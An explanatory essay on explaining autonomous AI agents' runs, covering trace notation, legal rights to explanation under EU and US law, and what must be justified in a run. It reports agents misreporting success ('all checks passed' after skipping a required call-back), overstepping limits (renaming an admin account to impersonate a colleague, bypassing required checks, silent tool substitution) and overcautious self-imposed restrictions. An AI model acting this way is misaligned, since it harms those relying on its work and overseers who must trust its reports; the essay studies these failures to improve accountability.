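# Explaining what autonomous agents do in health-care triage, financial operations and enterprise automation

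## What it means to explain an agent's actions

An AI agent is a software system, now usually built on a large language model, that works towards a goal by taking a series of actions, choosing each one based on the results of earlier ones. It can search files, query databases, send messages, change records and pay bills. In their survey *Transparency in Agentic AI*, Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026) find that banks, insurers, health-care providers and governments are deploying these systems while facing some of the strongest demands for transparency.

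Explaining an agent's action means giving a particular reader an account of why the agent took it. Most methods for doing this come from explainable AI, a field named after a 2016 call for research by DARPA, the US military's research agency (Tajouri, Meinard et al., 2026, *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*). Researchers built those methods for models that take one set of inputs and return one answer, such as a credit score. But an agent can go wrong partway through its work and still end with an action that looks sensible, which is much of why agents are difficult to explain.

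### The agent loop

There is no settled definition of an agent. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, acknowledges this but says that agents usually plan, decide and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that a user sets. The programmer Simon Willison defines a language-model agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

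A tool here is any function the model can call, from a web search to a bank transfer. In each turn of the loop, the model receives a text containing its instructions, the goal and what has happened so far. It writes some reasoning, then names a tool and fills in the details of the call. Ordinary software outside the model executes the call and adds the result to the text, and the next turn starts from this longer text. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer or reaches a limit on time, money or steps. *ReAct* (2022), the paper that named this alternation of reasoning and acting, separates the two by their effects, because a written thought changes nothing in the outside world and brings back no observation.

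Most working agents have further parts. IMDA lists a memory, which can hold notes from earlier work, controls (access rights, automatic guardrails, human approvals) and a log. It also distinguishes what an agent's tools and permissions allow it to do from how freely it may choose among those options. For example, an agent with a payment tool and a strict written procedure has wide powers but little freedom to decide how to use them.

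A step is one action and the observation that follows it. A run is all the steps from the instruction to the stop, and research papers call it a trajectory. The time-ordered log of a run is its run record, or execution trace.

### A prediction and a run

Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, put the difference between older systems and agents into notation. A conventional predictor is a fixed function,

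y = f(x),

where x might be a loan application and y the estimated risk of default. An explanation has to account for a single passage from x to y. How much computing goes on inside f makes no difference: a network that loops internally a thousand times still counts as one prediction, so long as people judge it only by its one output. An agent's run is a sequence,

τ = (s₀, a₀, o₀, s₁, a₁, o₁, …, sₙ),

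in which sₜ is the agent's internal state at step t, aₜ the action it takes and oₜ the observation that comes back. Success and failure belong to the whole sequence. Raza and colleagues supply the rule that links one step to the next:

aₜ ~ π(· | sₜ)

sₜ₊₁ ← Update(sₜ, aₜ, oₜ)

π is the agent's policy, which in practice is the model together with its instructions. It assigns each possible action a probability that depends on the current state. The agent samples its action from these probabilities, so two runs from the same instruction can lead to different actions. The update line then computes the next state from the old state, the action and the observation. A misleading observation therefore stays in the state and can affect every later action until some step corrects it.

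The state is also the hardest part of the sequence for outsiders to see. A log can record every action and tool result, but not how the model interpreted them. In *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026) infer this instead. They split the goal into separate requirements and use the agent's next action to judge whether it treats a given requirement as settled. They then search the trace for an observation that supports treating it as settled, and label the commitment "ungrounded" if they find none.

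Research on explaining sequences of actions predates language-model agents. Much of it concerns automated planners, programs that work out a course of action in advance, and *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) groups the concerns of that literature by who wants the explanation. In *Generating Justifications for Norm-Related Agent Decisions* (2019), Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues worked with an agent whose rules they wrote in temporal logic, a formal language for what must hold and when. The agent answered "why" questions by comparing its actual course with others it could have taken and measuring each against the rules. This required rules that a program could check. A language-model agent usually has its rules in ordinary prose, and it does not write down most of the options it passed over.

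### A supplier payment

Consider an invented case. A company tells its agent to clear the overdue invoices, and the run goes as follows.

1. The agent reads the queue of overdue invoices.
2. It opens one for 48,000 euros, which matches a purchase order.
3. It finds an email, apparently from the supplier, announcing new bank details.
4. It looks in the supplier register and sees the old account there.
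5. It reads in the company's policy that changes of bank details above 10,000 euros need a call-back: somebody must phone the supplier on a known number and confirm the change.
6. It searches its memory and finds a stored note, "call-back done". The note concerns an earlier change.
7. It updates the bank details in the register.
8. It pays the 48,000 euros into the new account.
9. It reports "all checks passed".

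A reviewer who looked only at step 8 could correctly explain that the agent paid because the invoice matched an order, was overdue and was within the agent's payment limit. The reviewer could add that the account on the payment matched the one in the supplier register, which would also be true, because the agent had changed the register one step earlier. This explanation would not reveal the fault, which is that nobody phoned the supplier about that change.

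In the notation, step 8 is a₇, because the count starts at zero, and the agent chose it given s₇. An explanation of that action alone takes s₇ as its input and identifies which parts of it mattered. But s₇ already contains the mistaken premise about the call-back. The note at step 6 introduced that premise as the observation o₅, and the update rule carried it forward. An adequate explanation of the payment must therefore go back at least to the note, and to the policy at step 5 that made the note matter.

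Looking only at the end of the run does no better. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a testing guide by the AI developer Anthropic, separates the transcript of a run from its outcome, meaning the final state of the environment. For example, an agent may say it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation. Comparing the transcript with the outcome catches false reports of success, but here the payment exists and the invoice has left the queue, as the company wanted. The agent broke the rule whether the email was forged and 48,000 euros went to a thief, or it was genuine and the supplier got its money.

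Vineis and colleagues' method would detect the fault if the requirement were worded as "a call-back confirmed this change". The agent treats that as settled at step 7, but no observation supports it, so the label would be "ungrounded". With the looser wording "a call-back is on file", the note would count as support and the run would pass. The result also depends on whether the log kept the note's date and subject along with its text. This general type of fault is not rare. In a test by Chaduvula and colleagues on fifty airline-service tasks, inconsistent tracking of state appeared 2.7 times as often in failed runs as in successful ones.

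### Explanation, justification and their neighbours

In step 7, the agent changed the bank details because an email announced a new account and a note recorded a call-back. This explanation is as true as the one for step 8, but nobody can justify the change. A justification is an explanation that also shows that the rules allowed the action and that the evidence available at the time supported it. The policy allowed the change only after a call-back, and the agent had no evidence of one for this change.

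Writers differ on how to distinguish explanation from justification. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) defines a justification as an account of why a decision is good, which need not describe how the system reached it. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) reports a similar distinction between how a system arrived at a prediction and why anyone should believe it. For Tajouri and colleagues, a justification offers reasons meant to make the decision acceptable to the person receiving them. The 2017 definition is a problem for agents that move money, because a company could defend a payment with excellent reasons that played no part in it. The stricter definition, which requires a justification to first be a true explanation, rules out that defence.

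*What goes into an explanation?*, from the UK's data-protection regulator, the ICO, treats justifying a result to the person it affects as the main aim of explaining it. It distinguishes process-based explanations, which show that an organisation followed good practice in designing and using a system, from outcome-based ones, which clarify the reasoning behind a particular result. This pairing suits a single decision. In the supplier run, however, the company could show that it had a sound call-back policy and explain why the agent paid, without showing whether the agent followed the policy on this occasion.

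Transparency is the broadest of these terms, and its parts have no standard names. Raza and colleagues use it to cover interpretability (insight into a model's inner workings), explainability (reasons that make sense to users) and auditability. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the US standards institute's risk framework, uses transparency for "what happened", explainability for "how" and interpretability for "why", so interpretability there concerns what an output means to its user. A contract or specification that uses these terms should define them. An example of transparency would be the company telling its suppliers that an agent handles their invoices and which changes a person checks.

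Traceability means that someone can follow an item back to its source. For example, the account number on the payment can be traced to the register update at step 7, and from there to the email at step 3. Auditability also requires that an independent person can reconstruct the run from its records and check it. *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (2026), which deals with a system that blocks suspect payments, treats the two as a single ability to reconstruct the reasoning behind a given block afterwards. However, a run can be traceable without being auditable. If the log shows that the agent read a note saying "call-back done" but omits the note's date and the change it referred to, step 7 can be traced to the note, but an outside auditor cannot tell from the record whether the note fitted the case.

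### Attribution, counterfactuals and reasoning text

Feature attribution scores how much each input contributed to one output. SHAP, a standard method, splits the output into a base value, which is the model's average output, and one contribution per input: f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + … + φₙ. In an example from Tajouri and colleagues, a credit model estimates the chance that an applicant will fail to repay. The base value is 0.4. A low income adds 0.2, two recent defaults add 0.3 and a stable job subtracts 0.1. The total, 0.8, is above the lender's threshold, so the lender refuses the loan. LIME, also a standard method, runs many slightly altered copies of the applicant's data through the model and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, which is valid only for cases close to that applicant. Applied to step 8, such scores would presumably rank the due date and the matching order near the top. Chaduvula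 and colleagues argue that explaining an agent means explaining why it took this action now, given its alternatives and its state, and that scores for single steps need to be connected into an account of the run.

A counterfactual states what would have happened had some input, step or rule been different. For a credit model, it is easy to compute by setting the number of defaults to zero, running the model again and reading the new score. Subtracting 0.3 from the sum is unreliable because inputs can interact. For the supplier run, one might ask what the agent would have done at step 7 if the note had plainly named the earlier change. Answering that requires restarting the run from step 6 with an altered observation, after which the agent may call tools whose outputs are not in the record. It also requires several replays, since the policy draws its actions at random. These replays directly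 test a suspected cause. If the agent stops and requests a call-back in nearly every replay with the clearer note, the vague wording mattered.

Reasoning text, or chain of thought, is what a model writes before it acts or answers. It reads like an explanation, and the run produces it without extra work. Suppose the agent had written before step 7 that the call-back was complete and it could go ahead. A reader who checked that sentence against the note would find the fault. But Chaduvula and colleagues warn that such text is the model's own report and can diverge from what drove the action, especially when tool results and memory dominate. They recommend linking each stated intention to the tool call and result that followed. An explanation's faithfulness is the degree to which it matches what actually produced the behaviour. Agreement with the run record is a weaker property and easier to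 test. In the supplier run, the sentence could be fully faithful and the agent would still have relied on the wrong note.

### Who asks, and what they ask

Raza and colleagues say that users want to know what caused a result, what process produced it and what it means for them. Other readers have narrower questions, as the supplier run shows.

| Reader | In the supplier run | Question |
|---|---|---|
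| Affected person | The supplier's owner, waiting for the money | Why did this happen to me, and how do I get it put right? |
| Operator | The clerk who supervises the agent | Can I rely on "all checks passed", or should I step in? |
| Approver | A finance manager with power to release a payment | What am I about to allow, and on what evidence? |
| Auditor | An internal or outside examiner | Can I reconstruct the run and test each control myself? |
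| Regulator | The authority that oversees the company | Did the company meet its duties, and can it prove it? |
| Developer | The engineer who maintains the agent | Which step failed, and what change would prevent it? |

*The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026), a framework for AI output that displays its evidence, puts the auditor's question more precisely: can an auditor reconstruct what the system did without privileged access from the vendor? None of the nine steps involved an approver, because the payment was within the agent's limit. IMDA gives payments above a set amount as a typical point for human approval. If the company had also wanted a signature for step 7, the finance manager might have received a request with "call-back done" attached and signed it. An approver therefore needs to see which change the note refers to before the action is taken, without having to search for it.

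*Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (2026) points out that an end user may want an explanation of a single decision, whereas operators and auditors may need evidence about the whole system over time. A regulator, for instance, would want to know how many other old notes the agent has accepted. Raza and colleagues propose using a single trace to give the user a plain summary, the developer the full detail and the auditor signed evidence.

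Somebody still has to choose what goes into the summary, and the affected person is badly placed to question that choice. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* notes that individuals usually lack the audit functions that institutions maintain. Where the law gives them a right to an explanation, that right mostly concerns a single decision. *Explaining Explanations in AI* warns that an explainer can pick explanations that discourage people from contesting a decision. The company in the supplier run has such an explanation available. If the money has gone astray, it can truthfully tell the supplier that it paid a matching, overdue invoice within the agent's limit.

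## What the law asks about a single automated decision

The best-known legal rights to an explanation would do little for the supplier's owner in the invented run. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects natural persons, so a supplier that is a company cannot invoke it. The right to an explanation in the EU's AI Act covers listed uses such as hiring and credit, but not paying an invoice. The drafters of these rules mostly had in mind a person who applies for something and is refused after a computer assesses the application. The duties in such cases are fairly demanding, and recent judgments have made them more so.

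### The GDPR's rules on automated decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organisation may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain its own safeguards.

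Article 15(1)(h) requires the organisation, on request, to disclose that it makes decisions of this kind and to give "meaningful information about the logic involved", as well as the significance and expected consequences for the person. Articles 13 and 14 require the same information around the time the organisation obtains the data. Only a recital, part of the regulation's explanatory preamble, mentions a right to "an explanation of the decision reached".

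Scholars therefore argued for years about whether the GDPR gives anyone a right to an explanation of an individual decision. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) describes that dispute and the doubt about whether Article 22 covers decisions that are largely, but not solely, automated. Two judgments of the Court of Justice of the European Union have settled much of this.

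### SCHUFA: when a score counts as the decision

SCHUFA is a private German company that sells credit scores to banks and other businesses. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and for the deletion of entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but it cited trade secrecy and would not disclose which elements it used or how it weighted them. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

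The German court that heard her case saw a gap here, which the Court of Justice of the European Union describes in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would owe no explanation because it had decided nothing, and the bank could not give one because it did not have the information.

The Court closed the gap by treating the score itself as an automated decision where clients give it "a determining role" in granting credit, according to its press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023). The law firm Noerr, in *ECJ judgment on SCHUFA score*, gives the test as whether the third party's decision "draws strongly" on the score. In passages quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, the judges reasoned that treating the score as mere preparation would have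 let companies circumvent Article 22, and that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases". They did not ban scoring, and left the German court to decide whether German law validly authorises it.

### Dun & Bradstreet: what the explanation must contain

In Austria, a mobile operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy enough in an automated assessment. The data-protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency told her it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The score it disclosed showed very good credit standing, which contradicted the assessment that led to the refusal.

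An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought CK should receive her input data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data get the same value. So that she could check this information, the expert also wanted a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union found "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and the result it produced. The organisation must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, so that she can understand which of her data it used. The judges derived this from the purpose of the right, since people cannot properly contest a decision if they do not know the reasons for it.

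Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The organisation must explain the processing even when it is complex. The judges suggested a counterfactual as one acceptable form of explanation, in which the organisation tells the person how far a change in her data would have changed the result. They also held that if the real assessment's result differed from the one the agency had reported to her, the agency had to explain how the assessment produced it.

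"Actually applied" in effect requires an explanation of an agent's decision to be faithful to what produced the outcome. But handing over the full run record would fail, because it describes every step. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) argues that compliance for multi-step agents will more likely depend on reconstructing inputs, tool calls, approvals and outcomes than on presenting the model's chain of thought. That seems right, but somebody must then condense the reconstruction into a short explanation. This explanation need not come from an explainable-AI method. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) takes the right to cover any evidence that helps people understand how the decision was made, which could include the one document the agent relied on.

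Dun & Bradstreet had also pleaded trade secrecy. The Court held that an organisation which believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the material to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. It also held that EU law does not allow Austria's rule, which generally excluded access wherever it would compromise a trade secret. A company that regards its agent's instructions as a trade secret would presumably also have to submit them to the authority or a court.

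### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 covers decisions that a human takes with an AI system's help. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* page, it applies when a deployer, the organisation using the system, takes a decision "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system. The text does not include the word "solely". The system must have a use listed in Annex III to the Act, other than critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then give them a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

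Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. After *Dun & Bradstreet*, the GDPR covers most fully automated decisions about individuals, so Article 86 probably matters most where a human approved the decision.

In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. These duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, according to the law firm Cooley. The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the classification rules, the requirements for systems (including logging) and the duties of providers and deployers.

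Article 86 is in a different chapter, and the amendments do not change it. The Act's general starting date is still 2 August 2026, and the law firm Steptoe confirms in *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* that duties the amendments do not address keep their original dates. People have therefore had the right on paper since August 2026, but it is much less clear whether anyone can use it yet.

One problem is that the right to an explanation depends on the system being high-risk, and the rule for deciding that, Article 6, is in the postponed part. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* treats classification under Article 6 as the step that determines which date applies. In mid-August, Kowalski (2026), a partner at the law firm DAC Beachcroft, still described the European Commission's guidance on classification as a draft. A person seeking an explanation could argue that Article 86 refers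 directly to the list in Annex III, which is already public.

The transitional rule in Article 111(2) is a bigger obstacle. For high-risk systems on the market before the postponed duties start in December 2027, the Act applies to operators only if the system's design changes significantly after that date. "Operators" includes deployers, so read literally, the rule suspends Article 86 for every system in use today. A narrower reading is possible because the European Parliament and Council explain the grace period as allowing further units to be sold without new certification, which concerns manufacturers more than people refused a loan. But the article's wording is broad, and the only provision it expressly preserves for all existing systems is the Act's list of prohibited practices.

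So Article 86 formally applies, but it is unsafe to count on it having practical effect before 2 December 2027. Even after that, it may have no effect on older systems that nobody redesigns, except that public authorities and their suppliers must comply by 2 August 2030. Agents could lose the grace period sooner than other software, since companies often replace the underlying model or add tools. Whether such a replacement counts as a significant change of design is an open question. The amending regulation mentions "Agentic AI" only in a list of codes for the bodies that certify AI systems.

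### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

In the US, the duty to explain a refusal of credit applies whether or not the decision was automated. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a creditor who takes "adverse action", such as turning down an application, must give the applicant the specific principal reasons or tell them they can ask for them. Saying that the applicant fell short of internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. The official commentary on Regulation B adds that the reasons must describe the factors the creditor actually considered or scored, which is close to the European "actually applied" standard.

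The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator, published two circulars on how creditors must explain refusals when they use algorithms. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the bureau took the position that creditors who base credit decisions on complex algorithms must still give specific reasons. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), it said that creditors could not rely on the checklist of reasons in its sample forms if those reasons did not accurately identify why they had refused credit.

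The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, according to its list *Withdrawn Guidance*. The underlying duty survives because the circulars were policy statements that interpreted existing law. The CFPB amended Regulation B in April 2026, but Financial Services Perspectives (2026) lists the rule's three main subjects as disparate impact, discouragement of applicants and special-purpose credit programmes, which do not include notices of refusal. Creditors no longer have an official statement of how the duty applies to AI, but a court could still reach the same conclusions from the regulation itself.

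Some states are adding their own duties. Colorado's amended AI law takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026), banks will have to disclose their use of AI in decisions that affect customers, show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan or account, and give them a way to correct errors. *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the rules also count loan servicing and debt collection as financial services. This matters because both consist of many small actions over months or years, which is the kind of work a company might give to an agent.

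### A loan application handled by an agent

The older duties are all framed around one decision about one person, made at one moment on criteria the organisation set beforehand. A credit score fits this description well.

Now suppose a lender has an agent handle a woman's entire application for an 8,000-euro loan. The agent reads the form, obtains a credit score and searches court records, where it finds an unpaid judgment against someone with the same name. It writes "possible match" in the file and moves the application to a queue for extra checks. It then emails the applicant to ask for proof of address within fourteen days. She no longer reads that email account, and the agent does not call the telephone number on her form. After fourteen days, it drafts a refusal on the ground that it could not verify her address, and a loan officer signs it.

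The application went wrong well before the refusal, when the agent attached a stranger's debt to the file. Without that note, there might have been no extra checks and no email. Yet the refusal looks like the decision, and "address not verified" is a true reason for it. Under SCHUFA, we can look behind the final act for an earlier output that it drew strongly on. That was easy with one score and one refusal. It is harder here because the note led to the queue, the queue led to the email, and the officer relied directly only on the draft.

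The applicant's lawyer could argue that the "procedure actually applied" includes the search of court records. This looks like a strong argument, because the Court of Justice required Dun & Bradstreet to explain how it had reached its actual result. The counterfactual the judges suggested would help her less, because it covers only changes in her own data. She could vary her income or age without finding the fault, since the record that mattered was about somebody else.

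That also undermines the assumption that a decision involves only one person. A scoring model learns from other people's data but does not normally reveal it, whereas an agent's run record shows the stranger's debt in plain text. If the lender thinks the explanation would disclose that person's data, it has to take the material to the supervisory authority or a court, as with a trade secret. The run can also affect people without making any decision about them, as when moving one application to the front of a queue makes other applicants wait longer.

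Legal delays also make an agent's decision harder to explain. An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had not explained itself properly, and the Court of Justice gave its judgment in February 2025. By the time a similar case reached judgment, the lender would probably have replaced the model several times and would have to explain the refusal from whatever records it had kept. The expert's proposed check also relied on a year of scores calculated by the same rule. Because an agent samples its actions, even two runs on the same day may not follow the same rule in that sense.

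The criteria may not be settled in advance either. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that it is hard to specify beforehand which personal data an agent will process, or for what purposes. An instruction to "check that the applicant is reliable" might lead an agent to check court records in one run and social media in another. This makes it hard to write the notice that the GDPR requires when an organisation collects data, unless the lender restricts the agent to a fixed list of sources. Answering a request afterwards is easier, since the tool calls show what the agent fetched, though not how much weight it gave to each item.

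### Delay and inaction

Suppose instead that the agent drafts no refusal and the application stays in the queue. Article 22 covers a "decision", which according to the GDPR's preamble "may include a measure". Moving a file to a slower queue is arguably a measure, but it would still need to have a significant effect. A two-day wait probably would not, but a wait that made the applicant lose a house might.

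An omission is harder to treat as a decision. The record shows the actions the agent chose, but no decision against telephoning the applicant. Explaining why it did not call means comparing the run with what the agent should have done, which requires a rule under which it should have called. If the lender never wrote one, it is unclear what an explanation would be about.

US credit law handles a lender's silence better, up to a point, because it sets deadlines. A creditor generally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If information is missing, Regulation B lets the creditor instead tell the applicant in writing what it needs, set a reasonable time limit and warn that it will not otherwise consider the application. If the applicant does not respond in time, the creditor has no further duty to notify them. An agent could therefore end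 an application by asking for a document, and the lender would never owe any reasons. This exception is mostly a convenience when a human clerk handles the application, but an agent that decides for itself when to ask for more documents has considerable control over when the duty to explain arises.

### When a human approves only the last step

The loan officer's signature affects the three duties differently.

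| Duty | Does a human signature end it? | What the applicant can demand |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | Possibly, if the officer made a real decision | The procedure and principles actually applied to her data |
| AI Act, Article 86 | No | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| Regulation B | No | The specific principal reasons for the refusal |

The GDPR rule gives lenders an incentive to add an officer's signature even if it achieves nothing. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!* notes that the right to contest a decision under Article 22(3) exists only where the decision was solely automated. A lender that has an officer sign off at the end of the run could argue that the applicant has lost that right, even if the officer had no realistic chance of noticing the mistake.

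SCHUFA weakens this argument, because the judges looked at how much the later decision relied on the score, not at who formally took it. Applying the same reasoning to an officer and an agent inside one company is an inference, though a natural one. In SCHUFA it mattered that a low score nearly always led to refusal, so a court might similarly ask how often officers depart from the agent's drafts. If they rarely do, that would not prove they sign without thinking, since the drafts may be good. The information available to the officer seems more telling. An officer who sees only the draft and that the proof of address is missing can check that the stated reason is accurate, but cannot discover that the extra checks began with a stranger's debt.

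### How far courts can stretch the existing terms

The existing rules may still reach agents, because courts can interpret legal terms broadly. In SCHUFA, the judges called a number sent to a bank a "decision". Few people would have used the word that way, but the narrower meaning would have left OQ with nobody to ask. A court willing to read the word that broadly could presumably find a decision in an agent's note or its choice of queue.

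*Dun & Bradstreet* supports the same conclusion. To interpret "logic involved", the Court of Justice compared the GDPR's language versions, including the Czech and Polish, whose terms can be translated as "procedure" and "principles". It concluded that the phrase could cover a wide range of "logics". An agent's run is easier to describe as a procedure than as a formula, so in this respect the law may suit agents better than it suited credit scores.

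This reply is convincing for cases like the loan refusal, where the outcome is clearly bad and the person affected knows about it, but it is weaker elsewhere. The reasoning in SCHUFA depended on information being split between two companies, which is not the case when a lender runs its own agent. Stretching the law is also slow. OQ complained to the data-protection authority in October 2018, the Court ruled in December 2023, and her case then had to go back to the German court. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* adds that Article 22's predecessor was hardly ever applied.

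Courts also rule only when somebody brings a case. An applicant whose file lapsed after an email she never read may not know there was anything to contest. If she finds out and wins, the court can order the lender to explain the search of court records, but it cannot recover a search result the lender did not keep.

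## What has to be justified in an agent's run

The problem in the loan case began well before the refusal. A specification of what an agent must explain therefore has to begin by listing everything in a run that needs justification, including the steps before the decision.

### From types of question to a list

Earlier research on explainable planning and explainable agency (the study of agents that can explain their own behaviour) mostly sorted explanations by the form of the question they answered. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez, 2025) collects these forms into a checklist for specifying or assessing a system. The forms include "did you?", "why?", "why not?", "why X rather than Y?" and hypotheticals such as "what if?". The checklist builds on the transparency standard IEEE P7001, whose scale for end users runs from 0 (no transparency) to 5 (explanations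 that adapt continuously to the user). Answering "why?" about a specific case is level 3.

Older agents could answer such questions because programmers built them from explicit parts. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) covers a classic design that stores an agent's goals as a tree. To explain why the agent fetched coffee from the kitchen, the method looks up the goal above that action in the tree, the conditions the agent believed to hold and any preference for this option over others. In *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (2018), an action is justified if the argument for it survives every argument against it.

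A language-model agent has no goal tree to consult, so anyone who wants its run explained must first choose which parts to ask about. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) suggests asking who broke the goal into parts, why the agent re-planned a task, which memories it retrieved or ignored, and which message another agent misunderstood. It also calls for "temporal accountability", which means explaining sequences of decisions as well as individual choices. The following list covers these targets and adds authority, omissions and the final report.

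| What needs justifying | Question | Evidence that would answer it | In the supplier run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading of the goal | What did the agent take the instruction to include? | The instruction, any clarification, the agent's plan | It took "clear the overdue invoices" to include changing bank details |
| Authority | Did a rule or a person allow this action for this purpose? | Permissions, limits and policies in force at the time | The payment was within its limit, but the change of account needed a call-back |
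| Evidence | What did it rely on, and did that concern this case? | Tool results and memory entries, with source, date and subject | A stored note about an earlier change |
| Choice | Why this action and not another available one? | The tools it had and any options it considered | It could have asked the clerk or held the invoice, and gave no reason for doing neither |
| Order and timing | Did each action follow what it depended on? | Time-stamped steps and the dependencies between them | It changed the register before anyone confirmed the new account |
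| Omissions and waiting | What did it leave undone, and did a rule require it? | The rule, and a log complete enough to show the gap | Nobody phoned the supplier |
| Hand-offs | Who took over which task, with what information? | Messages and confirmations of receipt | The call-back needed a person, and the agent asked nobody |
| Departures from procedure | Which rule did it bypass, and who approved that? | The procedure, the steps taken, any exception granted | It bypassed the call-back rule and flagged no exception |
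| Recovery from errors | Did it correct the cause, or only the next action? | The state before and after, and outside effects undone | None, because the agent never noticed the mistake |
| Stopping and report | Why did it stop, and is its report true? | The final state, compared with each claim in the report | "All checks passed" was false |

The same missing phone call appears in most of the rows. This overlap is useful because a check under any single heading can miss the fault. For instance, a test of authority that covered only the payment limit would pass the run.

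### Goal, authority and evidence

An agent can restrict itself more than its instructions require. *OptionWorld* (2026), a benchmark for long-term personal assistants, reports that self-imposed restrictions made up 18.9% of the problems it found. In some cases, an agent treated a ban on committing to something as a ban on asking about it.

A list of an agent's access rights cannot establish its authority without a statement of what the agent may use them for. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to get the location of some code from a colleague, Alex Turner, over the company chat. The agent, which was logged in as an administrator, renamed its own account "Alex Turner", then sent its question to a different colleague and waited. The administrator login gave the agent the ability to rename accounts, but nothing in the task authorized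 it to do so.

For evidence, Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Action*, offer an exact test. Let a be an action that changes something outside the agent, and R(a) the set of facts required before it:

Supported(a) ⇔ every r in R(a) is established before a.

The facts must also concern the right object. Reading that charge C1 was $49.99 does not establish the amount of charge C2, even if C2 was also $49.99. The call-back note in the supplier run fails for the same reason.

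The researchers built 656 test cases, including some from health care, law and finance. Claude Opus 5, running in Anthropic's own agent software, gave the right verdict in 97.7% of cases where it only had to allow, block or defer a proposed action. When it had to gather the evidence and take one correct action, it succeeded in 60.3% of cases. So good judgment about a described case is weak evidence that an agent will establish the facts before it acts.

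A justification should also cover evidence the agent saw and disregarded. Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs by teams of agents, using Claude to annotate each run under a written protocol. In 68 runs, the record contained evidence against an agent's mistaken belief before the failure became visible. Agents acted on that evidence in only seven of those runs. The annotations have no human agreement score, but each points to a specific step that a reader can check.

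### Choice, order and hand-offs

Justifying a choice means comparing it with the alternatives, and Raza and colleagues want agents to record the plans they rejected. Language-model agents leave most options unmentioned, so a specification can instead name a few alternatives, such as asking a person or holding the case, that the agent must always rule out before a consequential action. *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether agents refrain from acting when they should, describes a typical failure, silent substitution, in which the agent uses the wrong tool and presents the result as if it had used the right one.

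*Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks, codes steps done in the wrong order separately from missing steps. Suppose an agent has to refund a customer and then notify her. If it sends the message first, it tells her something untrue, even if the refund succeeds a minute later. Lin and colleagues also require later actions to use the actual results of earlier ones, so the message must quote the reference number that the refund returned.

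Hand-offs between agents can corrupt the task. In ten of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, a managing agent gave its team a garbled or substituted task description, so the team never received the real question. Each agent on such a team could justify its work, but for the wrong task. Raza and colleagues therefore recommend attributing outcomes at the level of the team, the individual agent and the tool.

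### Departures, recovery and the final report

An agent is sometimes right to depart from procedure, for example when a form has no field for an unusual case, but it needs approval from someone authorised to grant the exception. *AgentAbstain* describes some agents that instead recognised a constraint and rationalised going ahead, and others that devised a way around a required check.

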